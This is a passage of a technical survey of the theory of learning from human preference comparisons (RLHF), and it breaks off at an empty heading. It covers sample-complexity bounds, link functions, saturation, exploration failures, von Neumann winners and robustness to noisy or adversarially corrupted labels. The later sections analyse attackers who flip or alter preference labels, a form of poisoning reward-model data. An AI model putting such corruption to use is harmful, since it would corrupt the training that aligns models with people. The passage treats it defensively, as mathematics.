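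A learner that can also choose prompts and answers freely can avoid the dependence on C. The same paper proposes taking half of the comparisons from the current policy and half from a distribution over prompts and answers that the developer calculates before training. This distribution is an optimal experimental design, chosen so that the comparisons measure every feature direction adequately. Two rounds of about d(R/β)²/ε² comparisons each are enough. This result is compatible with the lower bound of Foster and colleagues because calculating the design requires the features of every possible answer to every prompt, whereas the learner in their lower bound sees an answer's features only after sampling it. Collecting all these features isn't feasible for a language model's full range of answers.

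### Choosing policies while learning

In tasks with many steps, the learner often controls only which policies it runs. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) studies a learner that selects two policies in each round, runs both, and finds out which resulting trajectory people prefer. Each trajectory's score is linear in d known features, which may describe the whole trajectory. Regret in each round is the average shortfall of the two policies.

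The algorithm keeps every policy that could still be the best, given the comparisons so far. From these it picks the two whose expected features differ most in directions about which the comparisons so far give little information. If the transitions are known, its regret over T rounds grows like d√T, multiplied by factors that depend on the size of the rewards and the link slope. If the transitions are unknown, the regret has additional terms that depend on the numbers of states and actions and the length of an episode.

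Pacchiano and colleagues cite a lower bound on regret rather than proving their own. The bound is of order d√T and applies to linear bandits, where the learner sees a numerical reward for each action. They rely on known reductions between that problem and learning from preferences. Average regret can then fall below ε only after about d²/ε² comparisons, which is 10,000 for d = 10 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. Under a KL penalty, regret can grow much more slowly, like log T, but it is then measured against the best policy for the penalised objective.

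A well-designed fixed dataset can achieve the same rate. Zhu and colleagues' upper bound for fixed data is about Λ²d/ε², leaving out the link slope, where Λ measures how poorly the compared pairs cover the best policy. For a single prompt, a classical theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz guarantees a distribution over answers that keeps Λ² at about d or less, which again gives d²/ε². In this worst case, choosing comparisons based on earlier feedback therefore gains little over choosing a good set from the start. Online learning helps mostly because existing datasets were rarely designed this way.

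Developers often have an old dataset and can afford some new labels. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) combines the two. In each round, the learner generates one answer from its current policy and one from a second policy, and obtains a label for the pair. It then updates on all the new comparisons and a random selection of old ones, with an added term that encourages exploration. The learner chooses the policies, but it can't choose the prompts or which answers the old pairs compare. Bose and colleagues don't require the old data to cover the best policy.

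Suppose the old comparisons in a linear problem already determine eight of ten reward parameters. The new ones then only have to determine the other two, so a requirement that grows like d²/ε² would fall from 100/ε² to about 4/ε².

In their abstract, Bose and colleagues claim sample complexity bounds "with matching lower bounds". But in their list of contributions, they describe the two lower-bound theorems as limits on purely online and purely offline training, which their hybrid method surpasses. Such bounds can prove that combining old and new data helps, but proving the method optimal would take a lower bound for every learner with access to both sources.

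### Choosing which pairs to label

Sometimes the answers already exist and the learner only decides which pairs to send to annotators. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) considers a fixed set of prompts with two answers each. The learner picks one pair at a time, based on earlier labels, and may repeat pairs. It succeeds if its final reward model orders every pair correctly.

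Their lower bound applies to each individual problem, unlike a minimax bound. Let λ be a way of dividing the labels among the pairs, and let θ be any alternative reward that reverses the order of at least one pair. Every learner that succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ on all problems without exact ties needs, in expectation, at least

log(1/(2.4δ)) / D labels, where D = max over λ of min over θ of Σ λᵢ · KLᵢ(θ).

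KLᵢ(θ) is the divergence between the distributions of answers to question i under the true reward and under θ. The best learner mostly asks the questions that help most to rule out the hardest alternative to exclude.

For a single pair with a gap of 0.2, the nearest alternatives have a gap of almost zero. The divergence is then about 0.005, and the bound for 5% error is about 426 labels, compared with about 81 in the two-answer problem. The bound is higher here because the learner must allow for a gap of any size, whereas the earlier learner knew that the gap was 0.2 in one direction or the other.

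The leading term in the guarantee for Zhao and Jun's first algorithm is close to this bound. Apart from logarithms and constants, the mismatch is at most 1/(8α), where α is the link slope at the largest gap. This is below 1 for gaps up to 1 but about 19 for gaps up to 5. The other terms can be much larger. With ten features and a largest gap of 1, the warm-up phase alone takes more than 170,000 labels. The algorithm also repeats every question from its main phase, because the confidence bound for the final reward model holds only if the questions don't depend on earlier answers. Its near-optimality is therefore relevant only to problems that need a very large number of labels anyway.

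A simpler greedy algorithm shows more clearly where the saving comes from. Standard designs select the pair whose reward gap is estimated least precisely. The greedy algorithm selects the pair whose confidence interval extends furthest past zero, and stops selecting a pair once its whole interval lies on one side of zero. Zhao and Jun compare the two on d unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small gap Δ and the rest have a gap of 1. The standard method spreads its labels almost evenly and needs about d/Δ² of them, whereas the greedy one needs about d + 1/Δ². For d = 100 and Δ = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

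Both algorithms concentrate on near-ties, where a wrong ordering loses the least reward. The lower bound implies that ordering one pair with a gap of 0.01 takes at least about 170,000 labels, although a policy that picks the wrong answer loses only 0.01. Zhao and Jun defend their goal by arguing that a reward model should do more than identify the best answer, since knowing the best of three answers doesn't reveal the order of the other two. They don't determine how much a more accurate ordering improves the policy trained on it.

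The goal of Zhang and colleagues' BSAD algorithm is closer to finding a good policy. The algorithm chooses which policies to run and which actions to compare in the states they reach. It looks only for the best action in each state, so it uses few comparisons where one action is clearly best, and it never has to rank the others. Near-ties for the best action still take many comparisons to resolve, but a learner that needs only an ε-optimal policy can leave the closest ones undecided.

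## How reward gaps turn into answers

Nearly all the bounds so far assume that people's answers follow a known link function of the reward gap. If the link is unknown, even exact win probabilities may not be enough to identify the best policy. The usual logistic link also makes large gaps hard to measure, which is why many upper bounds contain a factor exponential in the reward range R.

### Order without size

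Wang and colleagues prove two impossibility results with small examples of the same form. A policy chooses between two actions. Action a leads by chance to state s₁ or s₃, while action b always leads to s₂. People prefer s₁ to s₂ and s₂ to s₃, so the best choice depends on how the possible gain compares with the possible loss.

Suppose first that annotators never make mistakes. The rewards (0.5, 0, −1) and (1, 0, −0.5) for the three states then fit every answer equally well. If action a is an even gamble between the first and third states, it is worth −0.25 under the first set and +0.25 under the second, while b is worth 0 under both. More comparisons don't help, because they always come out the same way. A learner of this kind needs annotators to make some mistakes, because how often they choose the worse outcome is its only evidence of how much worse that outcome is.

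In the other example, people do make mistakes, but the learner doesn't know the link. People choose state s₁ over s₂ 70% of the time, s₂ over s₃ 80% of the time, and s₁ over s₃ 90.3% of the time. Two links fit these numbers. One is the logistic function, and the other is piecewise linear, with a slope of 1 for reward gaps up to 0.3 and about 0.52 beyond. Action a leads to s₁ with probability 0.61.

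| Link | Reward of s₁ | Reward of s₂ | Reward of s₃ | Value of a | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 | −0.024 | b |
| Straight pieces | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.005 | a |

(The printed proof gives s₁ probability 0.39 and s₃ probability 0.61, which makes b best under both links. Swapping the two numbers repairs the example.)

The two links differ in shape, and an error in scale alone would do less harm. Doubling every reward leaves the best unpenalised policy unchanged, and under a KL penalty it has the same effect as halving β. If every action's outcome is certain and there is no penalty, even the shape doesn't matter, because the best outcome is preferred to every other more than half the time under any increasing link. Zhang and colleagues' BSAD algorithm can work with annotators who never err because the annotators compare batches of outcomes by average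 reward, and so judge the gamble itself.

The wrong link loses at most 0.024 in the second example, so the lemma doesn't show that a wrong link does much harm. *Nonsmooth Optimization with Zeroth Order Comparison Feedback* (El Bakkali, Chayti and Saadi, 2026) tested the effect of a wrong link in a simulation that trained a small neural network through comparisons of its loss. The algorithm assumed a logistic link with a fixed noise scale. When the true link had a different shape, or its noise scale was off by a factor of two, the final loss differed by at most 0.1 from the 0.68 reached with the correct link. The loss started at 1.05, so a difference of 0.1 would be about a quarter of the improvement. The test was mild because it involved no gambles.

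### Saturation

Even when the link is known, comparisons give little information about large gaps. Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown number. Under the logistic link, one comparison gives Fisher information σ′(Δ) about the true gap Δ, where σ′ is the slope of the link. With n comparisons of the same pair, no unbiased estimate of the gap can have a standard error below 1/√(n·σ′(Δ)). A standard error of 0.1 therefore requires at least 100/σ′(Δ) comparisons.

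| Gap | Better answer wins | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 950 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 5,700 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 40,500 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 298,000 |

At a gap of 8, the worse answer wins about once in 3,000 comparisons, and the learner has to estimate the gap from how often that happens. El Bakkali and colleagues note that the information falls like e^(−Δ), where Δ is the gap. For a fixed pair whose gap spans the full reward range R, the number of comparisons must therefore grow like e^R.

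Some upper bounds are much worse than this. The one for the preference-to-reward interface (P2R) contains 1/α², which is about e^(2R) because the logistic slope at R is about e^(−R). For R = 8, e^R is about 3,000 and e^(2R) is about 9 million. The extra factor of e^R comes from using Hoeffding's inequality in the proof, which bounds the error in the share of wins over m comparisons by about 1/√m, whatever the true probability. When the true probability is close to 1, the share varies much less, by about √(σ′(Δ)/m). For a single pair, using this smaller error removes one of the two factors of e^R.

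Even e^R growth applies only when the learner compares the distant pair directly. Suppose one answer has reward 0, another has reward 8, and others have rewards of 2, 4 and 6. The learner can measure the four gaps of 2 and add them up. For a total standard error of 0.1, each gap takes about 3,800 comparisons, or about 15,000 in total, instead of 298,000 for a direct comparison. With enough answers in between, the number of comparisons grows like R².

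### Exploration that compares the wrong answers

Whether an algorithm needs an exponential amount of feedback therefore depends on which answers it compares. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) prove that some optimistic methods compare the wrong answers for a very long time.

The first example concerns value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), by Cen and colleagues. VPO fits a reward to the comparisons, with a bonus for rewards under which the best policy would far outperform a fixed calibration policy. It then draws both answers for the next comparison from the policy that is best for the fitted reward. In the example, a prompt has three answers. Answer a₀ has a reward of 1, while a₁ and a₂ have a reward of 0. The base policy gives all three equally often, and the calibration policy gives a₀ more than half the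 time.

With probability 4/9, neither answer in the first comparison is a₀. The bonus is then largest when a₀ is assigned a reward of zero and one of the others the maximum, R, and no data contradict this. The next policy gives a₀ with probability at most 1/(2 + e^(R/β)). VPO goes on comparing a₁ with a₂, which gives no information about a₀. With probability at least 0.16, the policy's penalised shortfall is at least ½ in every round after the first, until round e^(R/β)/2. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds, and regret grows linearly throughout. This happens because the best answer stops appearing, not because of saturation, since no true gap exceeds 1.

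One could instead draw the second answer from the calibration policy, so that comparisons address the uncertainty that earns the bonus. Li and Yan interpret two other optimistic methods, XPO and SELM, as doing this with the base policy as the calibration policy. In their second example, the answers a₀, a₁ and a₂ earn rewards of 0, R and R − 2. The base policy gives a₁ and a₂ with probability 1/κ each and otherwise gives a₀. Nearly every comparison is then between a₀ and one of the other two answers, and a₀ nearly always loses. The fitted reward is R for both a₁ and a₂, so the policy gives them equally often. With probability at least 1/64, the penalised shortfall is at least 0.01 in every round from the second to round min(κ, e^R/2). For R = 8 and a large κ, that is about 1,500 rounds.

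With R = 8, a₁ loses to a₀ about once in 3,000 comparisons and a₂ about once in 400. A learner needs about 1,500 comparisons of each with a₀, or 3,000 in total, to tell with 95% confidence whether a₁ or a₂ is better. If it compares a₁ with a₂ directly, the majority result of three comparisons is enough.

P2R has the same weakness because it compares every trajectory with one from a random policy. As the learner's policies improve, the reward gaps between their trajectories and this reference widen, and the answers become less informative.

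### Opponents that improve with the policy

These failures belong to particular algorithms, and an algorithm can avoid them by changing the opponent as the policy improves. In Li and Yan's algorithm, each comparison is between an answer from the current policy and one from the previous policy. The current policy also replaces the fixed calibration policy in the bonus. For a single prompt with A answers, and leaving out a term that hardly grows with T, regret over T rounds is at most of order

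κ^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

multiplied by a polynomial in A, R and log T. Here β is again the weight of the KL penalty, and κ describes how far the base policy conflicts with human preferences. If people strongly prefer one answer to another, the base policy may give the preferred answer at most κ times less often.

The average regret falls to ε after about 1/ε^(β+2) rounds. Li and Yan cite values of β around 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with RLHF, so the exponent is at most about 2.02, compared with 3 at β = 1. Greedy sampling's regret grows much more slowly, as log T, but its guarantee contains factors that are exponential in 1/β. Li and Yan conjecture that removing these factors necessarily makes regret grow faster with T. They have not proved this, or that their own rate is the best possible.

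Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, treat problems with many prompts. They answer a question that Xie and colleagues had left open, whether any online algorithm can stay efficient when rewards are large. Their main lemma converts win rates into rewards. Let y* be the best answer, y the learner's answer and y′ the opponent's. If y is better than y′ by at most 1, then

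r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20R · [P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)].

A policy that wins nearly as often as the best one against such an opponent must therefore have nearly the same reward. The condition on the opponent is essential because a much weaker opponent can hide a difference in reward. Suppose y* has reward 8 and y has reward 6. Against an opponent with reward 0, they win 99.97% and 99.75% of the time, respectively. Against one with reward 5, they win 95% and 73% of the time.

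Their algorithm, SE-POPO, obtains good opponents in stages. In the first stage, the opponent is the base policy. The algorithm learns a policy that wins against it about as often as any policy could, adding a bonus for answers that might win more often. This policy becomes the opponent in the next stage. It may still be far from optimal, but if the best answer beats the old opponent almost every time, the new policy must beat it well over half the time, which requires a reward higher by a constant amount. After about R stages, the opponent is good enough for the lemma to apply. The total number of comparisons is of order

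d · R⁷ · log N / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of candidate reward functions.

This is polynomial in R, but R⁷ is larger than e^R from R = 2 until R reaches about 21, where the worse answer wins roughly once in two billion comparisons. It improves on a bound with e^(2R) once R exceeds about 7. The theorem also assumes that the win probability is linear in d features. Under Bradley–Terry, rewards that are linear in a few features don't generally give win probabilities that are linear in those features, so d may be much larger than the number of reward features. An extension in the paper's appendix replaces linearity with a more general measure of complexity, which can also be large.

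The experiments give clearer evidence for the mechanism than for the size of its benefit. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on labels from a reward model. After three rounds, SE-POPO had a length-controlled win rate of 40.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 38.2% for XPO and 36.1% for DPO. On new prompts from the training distribution, all three won between 72% and 74% of comparisons. The tested version also leaves out part of the bonus because it was too slow to compute.

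A separate test used DPO and varied only the source of the second answer in each pair. When both answers came from the current policy, the third-round policy beat the base policy 91.2% of the time. When one answer always came from the base policy, the third-round policy won 89.4% of the time. Chen and colleagues report a much larger difference in average reward. Saturation can also explain why these win rates are so close, since a win rate against a weak baseline barely changes once a policy is much better than the baseline.

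Close opponents don't always exist. Suppose a task has three final states, worth 0, 1 and either 7.2 or 8.8. One action always leads to the middle state, and another leads to the top state one time in eight and otherwise to the bottom one. Which action is better depends on the value of the top state, and the wrong choice loses 0.1. People can compare the top state only with states that are worth far less. By the two-point method, an error rate of 5% requires at least about 1,700 comparisons. If people could also compare the top state with one known to be worth 7, the lower bound would fall to about 8. So in tasks with random outcomes, the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially in R, and the polynomial guarantees above don't cover this case.

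### The price of comparisons in optimisation

Keeping the gaps small also helps when a learner adjusts a policy's parameters directly, without a reward model. El Bakkali and colleagues study how to minimise a function of d parameters using only noisy comparisons of its value at two points. The noise has scale s, so a gap of Δ between the two values enters the link function as Δ/s. The goal is to find a point where some weighted average of the slopes within distance δ is at most ε in size.

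They prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of

d²s² / (ε²δ²)

comparisons on some function, even if the functions are convex and smooth. In the hard problems, the minimum lies at one of the 2^d corners of a small cube, and the algorithm has to find the signs of most of its d coordinates. Flipping one sign changes the outcome of a comparison very little. A comparison carries information of at most order ε²δ²/(ds²) about all the signs together, while the total that the algorithm needs is of order d. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives the bound.

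With exact function values, known algorithms need a number of evaluations proportional to d. When the noise is large, the comparison algorithm in the same paper needs about d · (s/(Lδ))² times as many queries, where L limits the slope of the function. The lower bound has the same dependence on d and s, at least when the algorithm starts close to the function's minimum, but it is informative only if s is at least about Lδ. The theorem's constant also makes the bound small. For d = 1,000 and εδ/s = 0.01, it reduces the bound from 10 billion to about 160. The extra queries are not all due to losing the size of the gap, because the comparisons are noisy while the function values are exact.

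P2R avoids this requirement when its class of candidate rewards is simple. The optimiser here has no such class, and each of its d parameters is a separate unknown.

In a simulated task of swinging up a pendulum with 16 parameters, reaching a similar result took only about four times as many queries with comparisons as with exact values. In another experiment, at a sixty-fourth of the original noise scale, comparing points at a fixed distance led to saturation, with nearly deterministic answers. Estimating one gap then took about 30,000 comparisons, so a budget of 200,000 allowed seven updates, and the loss stayed at 1.05. When the algorithm moved the points closer together as the noise fell, the loss dropped to between 0.63 and 0.66.

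### Preferences without a reward

All of this assumes that a reward exists. The psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1969 that people's preferences can be intransitive. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 80% of the time. No reward can reproduce these majorities. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equally many comparisons of each pair would rank B and C joint first and A last, even though A usually beats B.

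Wang and colleagues therefore also study a goal defined only by win probabilities, the von Neumann winner. This is a policy, usually a randomized one, that wins at least half the time against every other policy. In the example, it gives A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6, and it wins exactly half the time against each answer. A von Neumann winner always exists because it is an equilibrium strategy in a two-player game where each player picks a policy and tries to produce the preferred outcome.

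This goal needs no link function, so it can be applied directly to the first two examples in this section. When s₁ beats s₂ 70% of the time and s₂ beats s₃ 80% of the time, the gamble with probability 0.61 of reaching s₁ beats the certain action 50.5% of the time. It wins under either link, even though its expected reward is lower under the logistic link. The two goals coincide if a reward exists and outcomes are certain, but they can differ a lot when outcomes are random. In the earlier example of an action that usually earns 0.9 but occasionally 100, the steady alternative wins 52% of comparisons under Bradley–Terry, although it earns little more than half as much on average.

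To find a von Neumann winner, Wang and colleagues make two independent copies of the environment, one for each player. The only link between the players is a human comparison of their two trajectories. If preferences depend only on the final states, each player can run an existing algorithm for environments whose rewards change arbitrarily between episodes. After each episode, a person compares the two final states, and the winner's algorithm receives a reward of 1 and the loser's receives 0. If both algorithms have low regret, their average policies approach equilibrium.

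With S states, A actions and H steps, this takes about

H³S²A / ε²

episodes and equally many comparisons, where ε bounds how far the policy is from equilibrium. For 10 states, 4 actions, 5 steps and ε = 0.1, that is 5 million of each, leaving out constants and logarithms. For very large environments with linear structure, the count grows like d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷, which is polynomial but impractical. Preferences over whole trajectories return to 1/ε² under additional conditions. The count is then the sum of a term for learning the transitions and a term for learning the preference function, which is defined on pairs of trajectories and may be more complex than a reward. Each round also needs its own comparison, so the saving that P2R gets from a simple reward disappears.

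None of these counts contains the link slope. This gives another way to avoid the exponential when a reward does exist. Take a single prompt with A answers and Bradley–Terry annotators, and suppose a policy is within ε′ of equilibrium. The best answer then beats it at most (1 + ε′)/2 of the time. Because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows, a policy with a given win rate has the lowest reward when it mixes the best answer with a few of the worst ones. Its shortfall is therefore at most ε′ · R/(2σ(R) − 1), or about Rε′ for large R. Standard bandit algorithms have regret of order √(AT) against changing rewards, so two of them playing each other find an ε-optimal policy with about

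A · R² / ε²

comparisons, up to logarithms. For ten answers, R = 8 and ε = 0.1, this is 64,000. The two learners improve together, so each one's opponent gets better as it does. With many prompts, the count multiplies unless the learner can carry over what it learns from one prompt to the next, which again requires assumptions about how preferences depend on the prompt.

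## Whether the labels are noisy, corrupted or systematically wrong

The link function allows for annotators who sometimes pick the worse answer, but people also make mistakes that it doesn't describe. If these mistakes are random and independent, more labels make up for them. If an attacker chooses which labels to change, or if all annotators err in the same direction, the learner's error may stop shrinking at some level above zero, called an error floor, however many labels it receives.

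### Random and deliberate errors

Suppose annotators reverse each label at random with probability f. This multiplies the better answer's lead over an even vote by 1 − 2f. Even very unreliable labels eventually identify the better answer, but when the lead is small, the number of comparisons needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2f)², which is 6 for f = 30% and 100 for f = 45%.

Reversed labels may still distort the learner's estimate of the gap between two answers. An answer that leads by 2 should win 88% of comparisons. If one label in ten is reversed, it wins 80%, and a learner that doesn't account for the reversals infers a gap of 1.4. More labels make this estimate more precise but don't correct it. As with an unknown link function, the error matters mainly when outcomes are random.

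An attacker who can see the labels does more damage with the same number of changes. With a gap of 0.2, a majority vote needs about 270 comparisons for 5% error, but about 1,700 if an attacker can reverse any 50 labels. If the attacker instead controls a fixed share of the labels, even unlimited comparisons may not be enough. A small share ε can hide any gap up to about 4ε, because the Bradley–Terry slope is ¼ near zero. Two problems with opposite best answers then produce the same data, and every policy loses at least about 2ε on one of them.

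*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) proves a higher error floor for learners that observe numerical rewards. Even with one state and one action, corrupting a share ε of the rewards can make it impossible to distinguish two problems whose values differ by order √ε. The difference can be this large because rewards can be rare but very large. For example, a reward of 1/√ε that occurs with probability ε has a variance below 1 and adds √ε to the average, and an attacker who controls a share ε of the observations can fake it. A comparison label is a single bit, so the same attacker can shift a win rate by at most ε. For ε = 1%, √ε is 0.1, while the largest gap between two answers that the attacker can hide when the feedback is comparisons is about 0.04.

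Comparisons lose this advantage when gaps are large. At a gap of 5, the worse answer wins only 0.67% of the time. An attacker who reverses just those labels makes the gap look infinite.

### A limited number of corrupted labels

In online learning, theorists often fix the total number of labels that an attacker can change. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study a learner that chooses two answers to compare in each of T rounds, with rewards that are linear in d features. The attacker sees the chosen pair and the true label before deciding whether to reverse it, and can do so at most C times. Their algorithm has regret of order

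d√T/α + dC/α,

up to logarithmic factors, where α is again the link slope. They also prove lower bounds of order d√T and dC.

Corruption therefore adds a term to the regret bound rather than multiplying the term for ordinary noise. Over 10,000 rounds, √T is 100, so reversing up to about 100 labels at most doubles the bound. If the attacker instead reverses a fixed share ε of all labels, C equals εT, and the average regret per round never falls below order dε.

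The factor d appears because the attacker can see which answer the learner tries before deciding whether to corrupt the label. Suppose one of d answers is better than the rest, and the attacker replaces the label with a coin toss only when the learner tries that answer. The learner has no way to identify that answer in advance, so it has to try all d of them about C times each, while the attacker uses its budget on only one.

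Di and colleagues limit the damage by giving less weight to a comparison if few others bear on the same features, because a single reversed label there could move the estimate a long way. For the logistic link, they give a second algorithm whose bound no longer has 1/α in its main term in T. The corruption term still contains 1/α, which is about 150 for a reward range of 5. Their lower bound has no such factor, so it is unclear whether corrupted labels really do more harm when the reward range is large.

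Corruption costs more if the policy has to avoid bad outcomes. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, evaluate a policy by its conditional value at risk, the average reward over the worst share a of outcomes. When the transitions are known, their regret bound over K episodes is of order

(d/α)·√(K/a) + dC/(αa).

When a = 10%, the ordinary-noise term is about three times as large as for the plain average, and the corruption term is ten times as large. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that a cautious policy must be this sensitive to corrupted labels.

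### Several imperfect sources

Developers often collect labels from several annotators, or from both annotators and AI systems. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* examines when additional sources help. In each of K episodes, M sources compare the learner's trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. Each source's probability of preferring the learner's trajectory may differ from an ideal annotator's, but for every source these differences add up to at most ω over the K episodes. The paper measures regret by how often the ideal annotator would prefer the learner's trajectory, so regret can't exceed K.

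Every algorithm then has regret of at least order

min( K, max( √(dHK/M), ω ) )

on some problem, up to logarithmic factors. Two separate constructions give the two terms inside the maximum.

The square-root term is the earlier bound for perfect sources. In its proof, the learner chooses among d actions. One beats the reference with probability ½ + Δ, and the others tie with it. Each attempt yields M labels, which together carry information of order MΔ², and the learner has to divide K attempts among the d actions. If Δ is about √(d/(MK)), the learner can't reliably find the good action, and its regret is about KΔ, or √(dK/M). The argument covers only one-step episodes. The paper cites standard constructions for the factor H instead of proving it.

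The term ω comes from a problem with two actions. One beats the reference with probability ½ + ω/K and the other ties with it, but every source answers by tossing a fair coin. The answers are off by ω/K when the learner takes the better action and correct when it takes the other, so each source's total error never exceeds ω. The labels contain no information about which action is better, however many sources there are. Averaged over the two possibilities for which action is better, the learner picks the worse one half the time and has regret of ω/2.

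With d = 10, H = 5, K = 10,000 and M = 4, the square-root term is about 354. If ω is larger than that, adding sources of the same quality no longer lowers the bound. An ω of 354 means that each source may be off by 3.5 percentage points per episode on average, which is not a high error rate for human judgement. If ω were 100, adding sources would lower the bound until there were 50 in total. These thresholds are only order-of-magnitude estimates. With the constants in the published proof, and without the factor H, the first construction gives a regret of about 23, which ω/2 exceeds once ω is above about 46.

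The coin-toss problem also requires all sources to err in the same way. If some lean towards one action and others towards the other, their average may be nearly right even though each source is off by the full amount. The theorem therefore shows that adding sources can't correct an error they all share, but a more varied group might still help.

The same paper gives an algorithm whose regret depends on K, M and ω in the same way as the lower bound. With known transitions, the regret is of order d√(K/M) + dω, or 500 + 10ω in the example. If the transitions are unknown and also have d features, the regret has an additional term of order √(H²d³K). This term doesn't shrink as M grows, because all the sources judge the same trajectory, so adding sources doesn't teach the learner more about the environment. In the example the term is about 15,800, more than the largest possible regret of 10,000,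 so the guarantee is uninformative until K is considerably larger.

A learner that pools all labels as if they were correct can do much worse. On some problems, a standard optimistic algorithm that ignores the imperfection has regret of order ω√K. With ω = 10 and K = 10,000, that is 1,000 instead of 10, ignoring constants. The algorithm calculates its margin of error from random noise alone, so the true preferences can fall outside it. When they do, the optimistic learner keeps choosing the same wrong actions. The better algorithm gives uncertain comparisons less weight, as Di and colleagues do.

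To set these weights, the learner needs an upper limit on ω in advance. If the true value is higher, the guarantee no longer applies. The learner can't infer this limit from the labels, because in the coin-toss problem they look exactly like the labels perfect annotators would give if both actions tied with the reference.

### A corrupted share of a fixed dataset

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2025) proves guarantees for learning from a fixed dataset of N compared trajectories when an attacker can inspect the data and then change up to a share ε of the records. The attacker can change these records in any way, including both trajectories and labels. The guarantees assume that rewards and transitions are linear in d known features.

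The method first fits the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood, which looks for the reward that best explains a 1 − ε fraction of the comparisons and leaves out the rest. Finding the best subset is hard in general, so the algorithm alternates between fitting the reward and dropping the comparisons that fit it worst. If the data cover all feature directions well, the algorithm can pass the fitted reward to an existing offline method that tolerates corruption. Otherwise it keeps a set of plausible rewards and chooses a policy pessimistically, as the algorithms for clean data do.

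The guarantee depends on which coverage condition holds. The last two columns below show only the factor that depends on ε. The full bounds multiply it by powers of H and d and by a measure of coverage.

| Coverage condition | Dependence on ε | 1% corrupted | 0.01% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: the data vary in every feature direction | ε · exp(√log(1/ε)) | 0.086 | 0.0021 |
| Bounded generalized coverage ratio | √ε | 0.10 | 0.010 |
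| Low relative condition number | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |

Uniform coverage is by far the most demanding of these conditions. The other two compare the data with a target policy in different ways. Part of the difference between the last two rows comes from the algorithms. Under the relative condition number, Mandal and colleagues use an existing method that returns only a policy and an estimate of its value, so they have to approximate a gradient from those estimates. Under the generalized coverage ratio, their own method returns an approximate gradient directly, which gives the better rate.

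More data doesn't remove these errors. The error in the fitted reward has one part that shrinks as the dataset grows and another that depends on ε and does not shrink, according to conference slides by Mandal and colleagues. The powers of H and d also make the guarantees weak in practice. With H = 5 and d = 10, the factor H²d^(3/2) in the √ε bound is about 790, so the bound drops below 1 only if the attacker has changed fewer than two records in a million, even before counting constants and the coverage ratio.

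Mandal and colleagues list only upper bounds, but the two-answer problem gives a simple lower bound. If only one in C pairs bears on the choice between two answers, an attacker can concentrate all the changes on those pairs. This hides gaps of up to about 4εC, when that number is small, and gives a lower bound of about 2εC. With C = 20, corrupting 0.25% of the dataset can hide a gap of 0.2. Poor coverage thus reduces the amount of data an attacker must corrupt, as well as making honest data less informative. But this lower bound is proportional to ε, so it doesn't explain the √ε and ε^(1/4) in the weaker guarantees, and better algorithms might improve on them.

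A floor isn't inevitable if the corrupted share of labels shrinks as the dataset grows. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats wrong labels as sparse outliers. It gives each comparison its own correction term and adds a penalty that keeps most of these terms at zero. Its guarantees hold when the number of outliers grows more slowly than the number of comparisons.

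### Mistaken beliefs and reward models that can't fit

Annotators can be honest and consistent and still be wrong. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers annotators who judge an action by the reward they expect to follow, given their beliefs about how the agent will behave later. A person who thinks a robot can't cross a narrow bridge will prefer the long way round, even if the robot crosses safely every time. If the annotators' beliefs misjudge one action in one state by δ, and the policy switches to the worse action as a result, the loss is at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 10. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), appears in the bound because the policy may repeat the mistake whenever it returns to the state. The number of labels doesn't appear, because the bound assumes that the learner already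 knows exactly what the annotators prefer.

The reward model can be at fault too. Most of the theorems so far assume that the true reward is among the candidates the learner considers. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, drop this assumption for learning with a KL penalty. They write ζ for the largest error, over all prompts and answers, of the best available candidate. In the one-step setting, regret over T rounds is at most of order

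η · ( D · log(NT/δ) + Tζ² ),

where N is the number of candidates, D measures their complexity in a similar way to the eluder dimension, and δ is now the permitted chance of failure. Dividing by T shows that the average regret may never fall below order ηζ².

The error appears squared for the same reason that the penalty allows a faster rate. Suppose the base policy gives answers A and B equally often. A is better by Δ on half the prompts and worse by Δ on the other half, but the reward model's features don't distinguish between the two kinds of prompt. At best it scores A and B equally, so ζ is Δ/2. For Δ = 0.1 and η = 10, the penalised shortfall is then 0.012, however many labels are collected. Without a penalty, any policy that treats all prompts alike loses 0.05. Better features would remove the loss.

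In tasks with H steps, the misspecification term becomes ηH³Tζ². For H = 5, η = 10 and ζ = 0.05, this is about 3.1 per episode, while an episode's total reward can't exceed 5. Hong and colleagues' algorithms also need ζ as an input, although the learner can try several values if ζ is unknown. They study a learner that observes noisy numerical rewards, and leave comparisons and matching lower bounds to future work. They also warn that a KL penalty may not protect against reward errors that are occasionally very large.

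### Bias in some contexts

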